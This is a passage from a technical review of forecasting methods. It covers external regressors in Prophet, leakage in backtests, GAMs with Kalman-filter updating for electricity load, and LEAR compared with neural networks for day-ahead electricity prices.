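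Both types are linear by default, so a 20% discount has twice the effect of a 10% discount. An analyst who expects a different relationship has to add another column, such as one that equals 1 for discounts above 15% and 0 otherwise. Electricity demand rises in both hot and cold weather, so models of it usually fit a curve to temperature instead of a straight line.

### Prophet accepts external variables

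Prophet can use external variables, contrary to what some researchers have written. According to its release notes, version 0.2 added extra regressors in September 2017, about six months after the first release. The forecasting library Darts also classes Prophet as a model that takes future external variables. Döring and colleagues, for example, tested NeuralProphet instead of Prophet because they believed Prophet could not use such variables.

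The confusion may arise because Prophet requires future values. Its documentation page *Modeling Holidays and Special Events* states that the user must supply each regressor for both the history and the forecast dates. Someone with only past values of an economic indicator therefore can't use that indicator directly. Prophet is unlikely to gain a component for lagged regressors, because its developers put it in maintenance mode in 2026 and plan no new features.

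SARIMAX also needs future values of its external regressors. Döring and colleagues supplied them by forecasting each indicator with a simple linear regression. In one of their examples, an indicator of business conditions in the service sector improved the forecast for industrial cleaning supplies. They concede that this may be chance, since the indicator's trend happened to resemble the product's sales trend.

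### How much a regressor can gain

Let c(t) be the sales that the calendar predicts, and let d(t) be the difference between the temperature and its average for that time of year. Then

y(t) = c(t) + b·d(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is other noise with variance σ². The formula uses d instead of the temperature itself because the yearly curve already covers the usual warmth of July. The regressor can add only the part of the weather that is unusual for the date.

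A model without temperature misses b·d(t) + e(t). If d and e are unrelated, the variance of that error is

b²·Var(d) + σ²

A model that uses a temperature forecast with error u(t) instead misses b·u(t) + e(t), with variance

b²·Var(u) + σ²

The regressor therefore helps only if Var(u) is smaller than Var(d), which means the temperature forecast has to predict temperature more accurately than its seasonal average does.

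Suppose b is 2 cakes per degree, the temperature typically differs from its seasonal average by 3 degrees, and the other noise is 4 cakes.

| Temperature given to the model | Typical error in temperature | Error variance for sales | RMSE for sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 × 9 + 16 = 52 | 7.2 |
| Actual temperature | 0 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Good forecast | 1 | 4 × 1 + 16 = 20 | 4.5 |
| Seasonal average | 3 | 4 × 9 + 16 = 52 | 7.2 |
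| Poor forecast | 4 | 4 × 16 + 16 = 80 | 8.9 |

When temperature is used to forecast sales, a good weather forecast gives almost all the benefit of knowing the actual temperature. A seasonal average gives no benefit, and a poor weather forecast makes the sales forecast worse than leaving temperature out.

Prophet's documentation gives a slightly different rule, that forecasting a regressor is probably not useful unless the regressor is easier to forecast than the target. This is sensible, but a regressor can be easy to forecast and still not help. For example, one that repeats the same curve every year is very easy to forecast but adds no information beyond what Prophet's yearly component already contains.

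The documentation gives the example of a total that is less noisy than the series within it. If the bakery has fifty branches, their combined sales show the shared trend and seasonal pattern more clearly than one branch's sales do, so a forecast of the total can improve the forecast for each branch. The gain comes from estimating c(t) more accurately, which the derivation leaves out because it treats c(t) as known.

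Version 1.4.0 of Prophet, released in August 2026, lets users nest one Prophet model inside another to forecast a regressor. This is convenient, but a nested model with no inputs of its own predicts a regressor such as temperature from its trend and seasonal cycles. For most weather variables, this prediction is close to the seasonal average, so it will add almost nothing to the main forecast.

### Slopes, lags and rare events

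The table applies to a model that keeps the slope it learned from actual temperatures. When forecasts are noisy, a smaller slope works better. Suppose the temperature forecast equals the actual temperature plus an unrelated error of 3 degrees. With a slope of 2, the RMSE is 7.2, no better than leaving temperature out. With a slope of 1, it falls to 5.8. Training the model on archived weather forecasts, instead of the weather that followed, produces the smaller slope automatically. This doesn't help with the seasonal average, because that average contains no information about unusual days.

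Using a lagged regressor amounts to forecasting x from its own past. If the unusual part of the temperature follows an AR(1) process with φ = 0.7, today's temperature reduces the RMSE for tomorrow's sales from 7.2 to 5.9. Three days ahead the RMSE is 6.9, and a week ahead the benefit is almost gone. Today's sales also reflect today's warmth, so a model with one lag of sales and no temperature would already reach an RMSE of 6.3 for tomorrow. A lagged regressor therefore adds less to a model that already includes lags of sales than to a calendar-only model.

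Estimating the slope also reduces accuracy when the data contain few examples. Suppose a promotion adds 3 cakes and daily noise has a standard deviation of 4. After a single past promotion, the estimated effect is typically off by 4 cakes, so the RMSE on promotion days is √(16 + 16) = 5.7. Ignoring promotions would give √(16 + 9) = 5.0. After four past promotions, the estimate is typically off by 2, and including the effect lowers the RMSE to 4.5. A stronger prior would reduce the error after a single promotion, but Prophet's default prior for regressors, which it also uses for holidays, barely shrinks the estimate.

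### Monthly streamflow

Rain should be an excellent regressor for river flow. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2018), in *Large-scale assessment of Prophet for multi-step ahead forecasting of monthly streamflow*, tested it on 513 catchments in the United States. They fitted each model to monthly data from 1980 to 2012 and forecast the twelve months of 2013 from a single origin. A forecaster at that origin would not have had weather records for 2013, so they forecast rain and temperature with Prophet and used those forecasts as regressors in the streamflow model.

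They ranked eight methods by RMSE in each catchment, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). ARFIMA is a variant of ARIMA in which the influence of old values fades very slowly.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Prophet, no regressors | 3.87 |
| Prophet with temperature | 3.94 |
| Average for each calendar month | 3.95 |
| ARFIMA | 4.18 |
| Prophet with rain | 4.34 |
| Prophet with rain and temperature | 4.89 |
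| Seasonal naive forecast | 5.25 |
| Exponential smoothing | 5.58 |

(The figure for the seasonal naive forecast follows from the others, because eight ranks average 4.5.)

Adding weather regressors did not significantly improve the forecasts in any of the 513 catchments. Prophet ranked a full place lower with both regressors than with neither, and its RMSE was much higher in a few catchments.

Monthly rain and streamflow were still related, with a median correlation of 0.58. If that figure also held for departures from the seasonal average, knowing the actual rain would cut the RMSE by about 19%, since √(1 − 0.58²) = 0.81. But Prophet had forecast the rain from its own trend and seasonality, so Var(u) was about as large as Var(d) and there was nothing to gain from including it. Any mistake in the extrapolated trend would have made Var(u) larger than Var(d), which would explain why rain made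 the forecasts slightly worse. Including a second variable forecast in this way also adds that variable's forecast errors.

Prophet without regressors was also barely ahead of the average for each calendar month, which needs no model. Ranks do not show the size of a difference, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe most of the differences as small. The 513 catchments are also far from independent tests, because they all cover the same year and neighbouring rivers share the same storms. The ranking could change in another year, but the explanation for the lack of improvement does not depend on the year, because a seasonal forecast of rain never contains new information.

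### Tests that reveal the future

When a researcher tests a model on past data, the data file already contains the weather for every test day. The researcher can easily give the model that weather by accident, which lowers the 4.5 or 7.2 in the bakery example to 4.0. This is a form of leakage, the use of information that a real forecaster would not have at the origin.

*Cross validation with other forecasts as regressors*, by Benjamin Letham (posting as bletham, 2018), pointed out that Prophet's cross-validation function uses the true future values of regressors, which typically makes the error look too small. Using true values is harmless for a price or an advertising budget that the user sets in advance. For weather, the user has to replace them with forecasts issued at each origin.

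Leakage can change which model appears more accurate. Suppose a neural network doesn't use temperature but uses recent sales to reduce the other noise from 4 cakes to 3. Its RMSE is √(36 + 9) = 6.7. An additive model given the actual temperature has an RMSE of 4.0, which appears 40% lower. But if the available weather forecasts are typically wrong by 2.8 degrees, the additive model's RMSE with those forecasts is 6.9, and the network is more accurate.

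Giving every model the same leaked values is fairer, but it still exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose both models use temperature, and the error from other sources is 3.6 cakes for the network and 4 for the other model. With the actual temperature, the network's RMSE is 10% lower. With temperature forecasts that are typically wrong by 2 degrees, both models have the same extra error, and the network's lead shrinks to 5%.

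The danger is greatest for variables measured at the same time as the target. In the Beijing pollution study, for example, the four gases rise and fall with much the same traffic and wind as the particles, so their readings nearly reveal the particle level. Using a shop's customer count to predict its sales has the same problem.

The *Saving models* page of Prophet's documentation shows a legitimate use for such variables. Its example predicts the pedestrian count at one sensor from the actual count at a nearby one, to estimate what would have happened in a past period if, for example, a street had stayed open. The nearby count is available because the period is in the past. For forecasting, according to the page, regressors are effective only when the user can be confident in their future values.

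### Solar power with imperfect weather

Solar power depends so heavily on cloud cover that the accuracy of the weather forecast can determine which model performs best. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (Chen, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested six machine-learning models, including PatchTST, N-HiTS, a GRU (a recurrent network) and LightGBM (boosted trees), with weather inputs of varying quality. Each model used the past 72 hours to forecast the next 24. The data covered 100 sites in five American climate zones, with 2018–2022 used for training and 2024 for testing. A physical model calculated the power output from the weather, so broken panels and dirt could not affect the results.

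Instead of adding unrelated noise to each hour, Chen and colleagues imitated the errors of an operational American weather model. For sunlight, the typical error was

s·(1 + α·(1 − K))

as a share of the sunlight under a clear sky. K is the actual sunlight divided by the clear-sky amount, so errors grow with cloud, and s sets the overall size. The errors also followed an AR(1) process, because a forecast that misses a bank of cloud at noon is usually still wrong at one o'clock.

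As errors in the weather forecasts grew from medium to large, the networks that process the whole sequence lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a difference that a test with perfect forecasts could not have detected. In individual cases, these networks appeared to rely less on the corrupted forecasts and more on past output and the position of the sun.

An ordinary additive model cannot make this adjustment because its slope stays the same however reliable the weather forecast is. An analyst could add a second slope for cloudy days, when sunlight forecasts are worse, or train the model on archived forecasts. The experiment included neither remedy, so its results are evidence about networks and trees and only suggest a weakness in additive models.

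Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues (2026) compared Prophet with five pretrained forecasters in *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories*. They studied newly built solar installations, which have no production records. They used a physical simulation to create a substitute history for each of 440 sites in Australia, Britain and the United States, and the models then forecast a year of real daily production. Three of the pretrained forecasters can use weather data, and every model that accepts it received the actual weather for the days being forecast.

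In the first setting, each model forecast the whole year from the simulated history alone. In the second, it forecast 15 days at a time, with measured production added to the history as it became available. The table gives the MAE in kilowatt-hours per day for each kilowatt of capacity.

| Model | Future weather | Whole year, simulated history only | 15 days, measured production added |
|---|---|---|---|
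| Prophet | Yes | 1.006 | 1.007 |
| TabPFN-TS | Yes | 1.016 | 0.514 |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 1.019 | 0.537 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Yes | 1.056 | 0.599 |
| Moirai 2.0 | No | 1.297 | 1.109 |
| TiRex | No | 1.356 | 1.061 |
| Naive forecast | No | 1.630 | 1.425 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | No | 1.606 | 1.629 |

With only the simulated history, Prophet was as accurate as the best neural models. Once measurements were available, the three neural models with weather inputs had errors 41–49% below Prophet's. Prophet's error did not change, which Longarini and colleagues attribute to its "non-adaptive formulation".

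Longarini and colleagues fitted Prophet to the simulated history and did not refit it, so it never learned from measured production. The comparison therefore does not show that an additive model makes poor use of weather. In their own checks, the simulation's error against actual production averaged about 0.89 across the 440 sites, even though it used the actual weather. Most of Prophet's error of 1.007 probably came from its training data.

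Refitting Prophet would have taken little computing time. In Prophet's documentation, a refit on a daily series of page views takes 1.33 seconds, or 0.19 seconds when it starts from the previous solution. At the slower speed, refitting all 440 sites every 15 days for a year would take about four hours. A refitted Prophet would still be at a disadvantage in the first weeks unless the analyst removed or down-weighted the simulated data, because it would have only a few real days among many simulated ones.

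The benefit of weather data is clearer. Among the neural models that received measured production, those that also received weather data had roughly half the error of those that didn't. The models differ in other ways too, and the size of the gap depends on perfect weather forecasts, which Longarini and colleagues acknowledge make their results optimistic. Real forecasts are much less accurate for the second week than for the next day, so the gap over 15 days would be smaller in practice.

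### Promotions and prices

A shop's own promotions avoid most of these problems because the shop decides them in advance. The regressor's forecast error is then close to zero, and the model can gain the full b²·Var(d). Leakage is still possible, since sales records contain the prices actually charged, and a manager may have cut a price at the last minute because a product was selling badly.

*Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) compared models that received the price and promotion plan for the forecast period. The models forecast 28 days of daily sales or 8 weeks of weekly sales on nine data sets from four retailers. The main comparison was between LightGBM and a neural "world model", which keeps an internal state for each item and updates it one period at a time according to the plan. Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned both with the same search procedure.

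LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the world model on heavily promoted items in six of the nine data sets. It was also more accurate in price-cut weeks in all six product categories from Dominick's, an American supermarket chain. Those categories make up two-thirds of the data sets, so most of the evidence comes from one retailer. Still, it shows that a neural network is not automatically more accurate when the important inputs are known in advance. Averaging the two models' forecasts gave the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of data set and level of detail.

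None of the study's four kinds of model was an additive forecaster. LightGBM can learn on its own that a discount works better on Saturdays or for some brands. An additive model needs a separate column for each such combination, and enough past promotions to estimate each column's effect.

Promotions also affect sales on the days around them. Iyer and Dabbeeru cite studies that measured dips before and after a promotion, the later one because shoppers stock up at the low price and then buy less. A regressor that is 1 during the promotion and 0 afterwards misses this later dip. Prophet can model it if the analyst enters the promotion as a holiday with a window of several days, because each day then gets its own effect. If a discount adds 6 cake sales on Friday but removes 4 on Saturday, a model without the window will forecast 4 cakes too many on Saturday, even if the promotion plan is known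 exactly.

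## Electricity load and prices: additive models with smooth effects and updating

Forecasters at the French utility Électricité de France (EDF) predict electricity demand (load) with generalized additive models (GAMs), which can model the effect of temperature as a curve instead of a straight line. Grid operators must match production to consumption at every moment, and much electricity trades a day in advance, so the usual horizon is 24 to 48 hourly steps. Researchers have often compared additive models and neural networks on the same data at this horizon.

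### A separate model for each hour

De Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, give a typical GAM for load:

load(t) = day type + γ·T₉₅(t) + f₁(time of year) + f₂(latest load) + f₃(load a week ago) + α·t + β₀ + error

T₉₅ is a running average of temperature that gives 5% weight to the newest hour and 95% to the previous average. Buildings warm up and cool down slowly, so heating depends on the past day's weather as well as the current hour's. An hour's influence on the average halves about every 13.5 hours. The latest load is the load at the same hour on the most recent day for which the forecaster has data.

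De Vilmarest and Goude fit this model separately for each hour of the day, so the Saturday effect can be large at 3 p.m. and small at 3 a.m. But if the 7 a.m. forecast is off by 30 MW, the 8 a.m. model doesn't adjust for it. They therefore forecast the residual from the residuals over the last 24 available hours, as in the Prophet corrections described earlier. In two ordinary months at the start of 2020, this correction reduced the GAM's MAE from 20.7 to 19.3 MW.

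### Splines and the smoothing penalty

Each f in the formula is a spline, a chain of short cubic curves that join without a visible kink. To build one, the software adds up fixed, hill-shaped curves spread along the horizontal axis:

f(x) = c₁·B₁(x) + c₂·B₂(x) + …

The basis functions B are fixed in advance and regression estimates only their coefficients c, so fitting a curve is still a linear regression. For the time of year, a cyclic spline makes the end of the curve on December 31 meet its start on January 1.

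With many hills, the curve could follow every accident in the data. The fit therefore minimises

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ·∫f″(x)² dx

where f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. If λ is zero, the curve wiggles freely, and if λ is huge, it becomes a straight line. Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015), in *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*, choose λ by generalized cross-validation, which estimates the error on unseen data from the fit itself. The usual score is n·RSS/(n − d)², where n is the number of observations, RSS the sum of squared residuals and d the effective number of parameters. Suppose that on 1,000 days a smooth curve with d = 10 has an RSS of 400,000, and a wigglier one with d = 30 has 390,000. Their scores are 408 and 414, so the smoother curve wins although it fits the past slightly worse. In Prophet, by contrast, the analyst has to fix the flexibility of each seasonal curve in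 advance by choosing its Fourier order.

The temperature curve usually comes out U-shaped. Suppose that load rises by 20 MW for each degree below 15°C, because people heat, and by 20 MW for each degree above 22°C, because they cool. Compared with a mild day, load is 300 MW higher at 0°C and 160 MW higher at 30°C. A straight line through these points slopes gently downwards, so it forecasts far too little on hot days and too much on mild ones. (The GAM above does use a straight line for T₉₅, but its time-of-year curve can absorb part of the difference between summer and winter.)

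A smooth effect can also depend on two inputs. The French national model described below contains a surface over temperature and date, so the temperature curve can change over the years as people replace their heating. An analyst can still plot this surface, although it is harder to read than a curve.

### GEFCom2014

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) had separate tracks for load, price, wind and solar power. *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that it attracted 581 participants from 61 countries. Entrants had to forecast 99 quantiles for each hour. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The organisers scored each quantile with the pinball loss. At the 90% level, a forecast that is 10 MW too low adds 9 points to the loss and one that is 10 MW too high adds 1, so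 the expected loss is lowest when the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast.

Software for fitting curved quantiles directly gave Gaillard and colleagues numerical trouble, so they split the task:

1. Fit a GAM to the load, which gives its expected value.
2. Fit a second GAM to the squared residuals, which gives the variance.
3. For each quantile, run a linear quantile regression on the outputs of the two GAMs.

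In *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression* (2017), Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues, including Goude and Nédellec, later developed a way to fit the additive quantile curves directly.

*Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (2015) lists Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec first among the winners in both the load and price tracks. The second load team, also from EDF, combined a semi-parametric regression with simulated temperatures, as Dordonnat, Pichavant and Pierrot (2016) describe in *GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting using time series and semi-parametric regression models*. A neural network took third place in the price track, and Dudek (2016) presents it in *Multilayer perceptron for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electricity price forecasting*.

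These wins are weaker evidence about short horizons than they look. Each load task covered a whole month, and Gaillard and colleagues used a separate time-series model for the first two days. They used the GAMs mainly for longer horizons, where the temperature is unknown and recent load hardly matters. The price track did require forecasts of the next day's prices, but there the team combined many forecasters, including autoregressions, random forests and boosted trees. The ranking therefore supports additive models as part of a skilled team's method, but it does not show that a GAM alone would have beaten Dudek's network. Networks have also improved a great deal since 2014.

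### Updating the coefficients

When governments imposed lockdowns in March 2020, offices and factories shut and electricity load changed within days. A GAM fitted to earlier years kept predicting normal weekday load. De Vilmarest and Goude tried a forecaster that treated every day as a Saturday.

A more general remedy is to keep the fitted curves and let their sizes change. Let e₁(t), e₂(t), … be the GAM's effects at time t, such as the number of megawatts that its time-of-year curve adds. The updated model multiplies each one by a coefficient θ:

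load(t) = θ₁·e₁(t) + θ₂·e₂(t) + … + noise

The coefficients follow a random walk, so each can drift a little between one observation and the next. A Kalman filter estimates them as data arrive. With e for the list of effects, P for the uncertainty about the coefficients and σ² for the variance of the noise, each new observation changes the coefficients by

K × (actual load − forecast), where K = P·e / (eᵀ·P·e + σ²)

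The gain K sets how much of the error the filter attributes to outdated coefficients rather than noise. P shrinks with each update because the new observation provides information about the coefficients, and then grows by a fixed amount Q because they may have drifted.

For example, suppose a model has a single effect of 1,000 MW and θ = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 20 MW, and uncertainty about θ adds another 20 MW. In a lockdown, the load falls to 900 MW and stays there. Because the two kinds of uncertainty are equal, the filter corrects half the error and forecasts 950 MW for the next day. If Q restores the uncertainty that each update removes, the next two forecasts are 925 and 912.5 MW. In this simple case, the filter is exponential smoothing with α = 0.5.

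If Q is zero, the filter gives old and new data equal weight, much like refitting on the whole history every day. After a stable year, it would correct only about 0.3% of the error on the first day of the lockdown. The choice of Q therefore matters more than the decision to update.

When the model has several effects, the filter also changes some coefficients more than others. An error on a very cold day mostly alters the temperature coefficient, because the temperature effect is large that day. When de Vilmarest and Goude estimated Q from data before 2020, the temperature coefficient moved fastest.

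A Q that suits calm years is too small for a lockdown. One solution is to make Q large on March 1, 2020 only, but someone has to know the date. VIKING, short for Variational Bayesian Variance Tracking, instead estimates Q and σ² along with the coefficients. This joint estimation has no exact solution, so at each step VIKING uses the closest approximation made of separate normal distributions. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) applies the same family of filters to French demand during the energy crisis of 2022.

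### The post-Covid competition

De Vilmarest and Goude won a competition that tested forecasts under these conditions. The organisers supplied weather forecasts and hourly load since March 2017 for an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW. Each day, entrants received data up to 8 a.m. and forecast all 24 hours of the next day, 16 to 40 steps ahead. The organisers scored the forecasts by MAE over 30 days, from January 18 to February 16, 2021.

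The supplied temperature forecasts had an average error of 3.0°C in 2020, compared with 2.1°C for simply repeating the latest available temperature for the same hour. De Vilmarest and Goude regressed the actual temperature on the forecast and its recent errors, which reduced the average error to 1.7°C.

They then compared four models fitted to pre-2020 data. The neural network had two hidden layers of 15 and 10 units, and the filter updated only its last layer. All errors are in megawatts and include the correction from the last 24 hours.

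| Model | Early 2020, no updating | 2021 test, no updating | 2021 test, Q = 0 | 2021 test, VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 27.0 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 14.4 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 15.7 | 11.5 |
| GAM | 19.3 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 12.5 |

In early 2020, before the lockdowns, the GAM was the most accurate model. A year later it was much less accurate than the plain autoregression. The autoregression's error fell by almost half, so the 2021 test was evidently easier for a model that relies on recent load, but the GAM's error rose. VIKING reduced the GAM's error by 44%. Updating with Q = 0 achieved only about half of that improvement, and it made the neural network less accurate.

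After updating, the GAM and the network were practically tied, and the linear regression beat both. That regression is also an additive model, with linear effects for temperature, wind, cloud and past load. A filter with a larger fixed Q did slightly better than VIKING, with errors of 11.2 MW for the linear regression and 12.4 MW for the GAM. A random forest retrained every day had an error of 15.0 MW.

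In *Advances in probabilistic forecasting*, Weron (2015) reproduces a rough estimate that a utility with a peak load of 1 GW saves about $300,000 a year by cutting the percentage error of its short-term load forecasts by 1%. If that means one percentage point, updating the GAM would save a utility of this size about $270,000 a year, and replacing the updated GAM with the updated network would save about another $5,000.

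The winning entry was a weighted mix of many forecasters, with weights that depended on their recent accuracy. Its error was 10.84 MW, and de Vilmarest and Goude calculate that it would have been 10.51 MW if they had not kept changing the method by hand during the month. A tidied version with 28 forecasters, including neural networks, had an error of 10.9 MW.

One month of data from one place is not enough to show which model is best. The same team built all four models, the network was tiny, and the team improved VIKING after the competition. The gain from updating is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but the order of the three best updated models could easily change.

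### French national load in 2023 and 2024

*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) applies an updated GAM to the whole of France. The model includes separate weekday patterns for public holidays and for "bridge" days between a holiday and a weekend, as well as effects for school holidays, cloud cover, two running averages of temperature, and a price signal that shows some customers when electricity is expensive.

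The test used weather forecasts, so it avoided the leakage that makes many results with regressors too optimistic. De Vilmarest and colleagues ran the model once with each of three weather forecasts and combined the resulting load forecasts. The table gives the 24-hour-ahead RMSE in megawatts.

| Weather forecast | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Météo-France | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| European Centre, high resolution | 1,112 | 1,000 |
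| European Centre, ensemble | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Plain average of the three load forecasts | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights, chosen on 2021–2022 | 1,085 | 961 |

These errors are about 2% of France's average load of roughly 50,000 MW. Averaging the forecasts reduced the RMSE by 1–4% compared with the best single forecast, and more elaborate weights reduced it almost no further.

At shorter horizons, de Vilmarest and colleagues add a fraction of the model's latest error to the forecast, with a separate fraction for each horizon. The fraction is large for the next few hours and then declines. They fit this correction separately for each quantile, so it also adjusts the width of the forecast interval.

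A Kalman filter produces an interval of nearly constant width. De Vilmarest and colleagues used a second additive model to let the width vary with the season, holidays, temperature and cloud cover. This lowered the pinball loss by 14% at the 1% quantile and 11% at the 99% quantile, but the average over all quantiles improved by little more than 1%. Disagreement between the three weather forecasts was also a useful sign of uncertainty. The experiment compares only versions of the same GAM, so it doesn't show how such a model ranks against a neural one.

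### Prophet on hourly load

Default Prophet lacks most of what makes these GAMs accurate.

| Feature | GAM for load | Default Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Curve, often on running averages | None; a straight line if the user adds it |
| Daily shape | Can differ for every type of day | The same every day |
| Recent load | Lags and a correction for recent errors | None |
| New data | Filter updates the coefficients | No effect until the user refits |

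Users can close some of these gaps. Adding one column for degrees below 15°C and another for degrees above 22°C gives Prophet a V-shaped temperature effect. Separate daily cycles for weekdays and weekends fix much of the second problem. On the university building described earlier, the better Prophet version came much closer to boosted trees than the basic one did.

*A Stability-Driven Framework for Long-Term Hourly Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Dhar, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies forecasts several years ahead, but it also tests Prophet on day-ahead forecasts of hourly load in Singapore. The table shows MAPE in percent. Harmonic regression combines Fourier terms with ARIMA errors, and the decomposition method removes several seasonal cycles before applying ARIMA.

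| Model | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 2.81 | 3.32 | 5.41 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| Prophet | 3.65 | 3.14 | 4.35 | 5.26 | 6.15 |
| Decomposition and ARIMA | 3.35 | 3.36 | 4.49 | 5.06 | 2.85 |
| Harmonic regression | 3.61 | 3.56 | 4.54 | 6.42 | 3.27 |
| SARIMAX | 6.22 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 7.45 | 5.40 |

Prophet had the lowest error on Singapore's electricity load in 2019 and 2020, by small margins, but in 2022 its error was about twice that of the two best models. Singapore should suit a calendar-only model, because it is hot all year and, as Dhar and colleagues show, the relative load of each hour of the week barely changed between 2004 and 2022. A change in the level of demand after the pandemic would produce the 2022 result, because Prophet's trend reacts slowly.

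Exponential smoothing had an unfair advantage because its seasonal pattern is an average over 2004 to 2022, which includes all the test years. The decomposition method is a better benchmark. Its error averaged 3.8% over the five years, compared with 4.5% for Prophet. The updated GAM's MAE in the post-Covid competition was lower, at about 1.2% of average load, but the places and periods differ too much for the difference to measure the value of a GAM.

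### LEAR: a long regression for prices

Electricity prices are harder to forecast than load. They jump when a power station fails, and they can fall below zero when there is too much wind or sun. The standard additive model for them is LEAR, an autoregression with external variables whose weights come from LASSO, a form of penalised regression. Lago and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, use it as one of two reference models in an open benchmark. LEAR has a separate equation for each hour of the next day, and each equation starts with 247 inputs:

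| Input | Number |
|---|---|
| All 24 hourly prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier | 96 |
| Hourly forecasts of two market variables for the day itself | 48 |
| The same forecasts for one and seven days earlier | 96 |
| Day of the week | 7 |

The market variables differ by country. For Germany, they are forecasts of load and of wind and solar output, which traders have before the auction.

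An ordinary regression with 247 weights and a few months of data would mostly fit noise. LASSO instead minimises

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ·Σ|θ|

LASSO penalizes the absolute values of the weights, which makes many of them exactly zero, so it selects inputs as it fits. The ridge penalty in Silverkite shrinks weights but rarely sets any to zero. Lago and colleagues choose λ again every day.

They also transform the prices with the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(x + √(x² + 1)). For large values it behaves like a logarithm, which reduces the effect of price spikes, but it is also defined for zero and negative prices. Because the forecast is a sum on this transformed scale, the number of euros that an input adds depends on the other inputs.

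LEAR is harder to interpret than a GAM. An analyst can add up the contributions of yesterday's prices or of the wind forecast, but individual weights mean little. The prices at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m., for example, are so similar that LASSO may select one in today's fit and the other in tomorrow's.

Lago and colleagues refit LEAR daily on histories of 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years and 4 years, and average the four forecasts. Models fit to the short histories adapt quickly to a changed market, while those fit to the long ones have steadier weights. This serves the same purpose as the Kalman filter's Q but is much simpler.

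### LEAR against a deep network

The other reference model is a neural network with two hidden layers, which forecasts all 24 prices together from nearly the same inputs. Lago and colleagues chose its inputs and settings with an automatic search of 1,500 trials on data from before the test period. They ran the search four times and averaged the forecasts of the four resulting networks, which they also retrained daily.

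The benchmark covers five markets: the Nordic countries, a zone in Illinois, Belgium, France and Germany. Each has a two-year test period between 2015 and 2018. The table compares the averaged versions of both models, with MAEs in each market's currency per megawatt-hour. The last two columns show how far LEAR's error was above or below the network's.

| Market | LEAR, MAE | Network, MAE | Difference in MAE | Difference in RMSE |
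|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 1.738 | 1.667 | +4% | +1% |
| Illinois | 3.013 | 2.779 | +8% | +11% |
| Belgium | 6.140 | 5.821 | +5% | −1% |
| France | 3.980 | 3.910 | +2% | −9% |
| Germany | 3.609 | 3.441 | +5% | +9% |

Both models were much better than repeating the price from a week earlier. LEAR's MAE was 40–60% below that benchmark.

The network had the lower MAE in every market. Lago and colleagues tested the differences with the Giacomini–White test, which is similar to the Diebold–Mariano test but also accounts for errors in estimating the models. The averaged network was significantly more accurate than every other model in all five markets. With two years of daily forecasts, even a 2% gap can be statistically significant.

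The tests use absolute errors, which the network was trained to minimise, whereas LEAR was fitted to minimise squared errors. LEAR had a lower RMSE than the network in Belgium and France, where price spikes were very common, but not in Illinois, where they were also frequent. Lago and colleagues prefer MAE because the cost of buying electricity is proportional to its price. A trader who worries most about rare, very expensive errors might reasonably prefer RMSE, and would then choose LEAR over the network in France.

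Averaging forecasts mattered about as much as the type of model. It reduced LEAR's MAE by 3–11% compared with the best single version. The averaged LEAR was within 2% of the best single network in four markets and 3% better in France, even though Lago and colleagues chose that network by its test score. Comparing a single LEAR with an averaged network would overstate the benefit of hidden layers.

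On a laptop, a daily refit takes 1–10 seconds for one LEAR and 20–25 seconds for the average of four. One neural network takes 2–5 minutes and four take 8–20 minutes, after a search that takes about a day per network. Lago and colleagues suggest 30 to 60 minutes as the practical limit for the daily auction, so a trader in a single market has time to run either model. LEAR's speed matters more to someone who forecasts dozens of markets or has to rerun years of past forecasts to test each change.

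## Short histories, many series and pretrained models

The electricity models learned from years of hourly data, but a new shop may have only 24 monthly sales figures. A common argument for additive models is that they need less data than neural networks because they assume more about the series.

### The cost of estimating a pattern

Suppose the bakery's monthly sales have no trend, and the owner wants to know whether to forecast each calendar month separately. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, S² the variance of the true monthly pattern and K the number of years on record. The average for each calendar month rests on K values, so its forecasts have an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/K). One average for all months has an expected squared error of S² + σ²(1 + 1/(12K)). Separate averages are better only if

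S² > 11σ²/(12K)

To be worth estimating from two years of data, the monthly pattern must have nearly half the variance of the noise. Ten years of data lowers that threshold to 9%. When the history is short, a model that omits a real monthly pattern can therefore beat one that includes it.

In an ordinary linear regression, estimating p weights from n observations adds roughly a fraction p/n to the squared error. Priors and penalties reduce this added error by keeping weights near zero unless the data provide clear evidence otherwise.

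For a monthly series with 58 training points, Prophet has 47 coefficients: a level, a slope, 25 possible slope changes and 20 yearly weights. That is almost one per data point, but the prior keeps most of the slope changes near zero, and with one value a month the 20 yearly weights can produce only about 11 independent seasonal patterns.

An LSTM layer with 64 cells and 9 inputs is much larger. Each cell has four small functions, and each function has a weight for every input, a weight for every cell's previous output and one offset:

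4 × 64 × (9 + 64 + 1) = 18,944 weights

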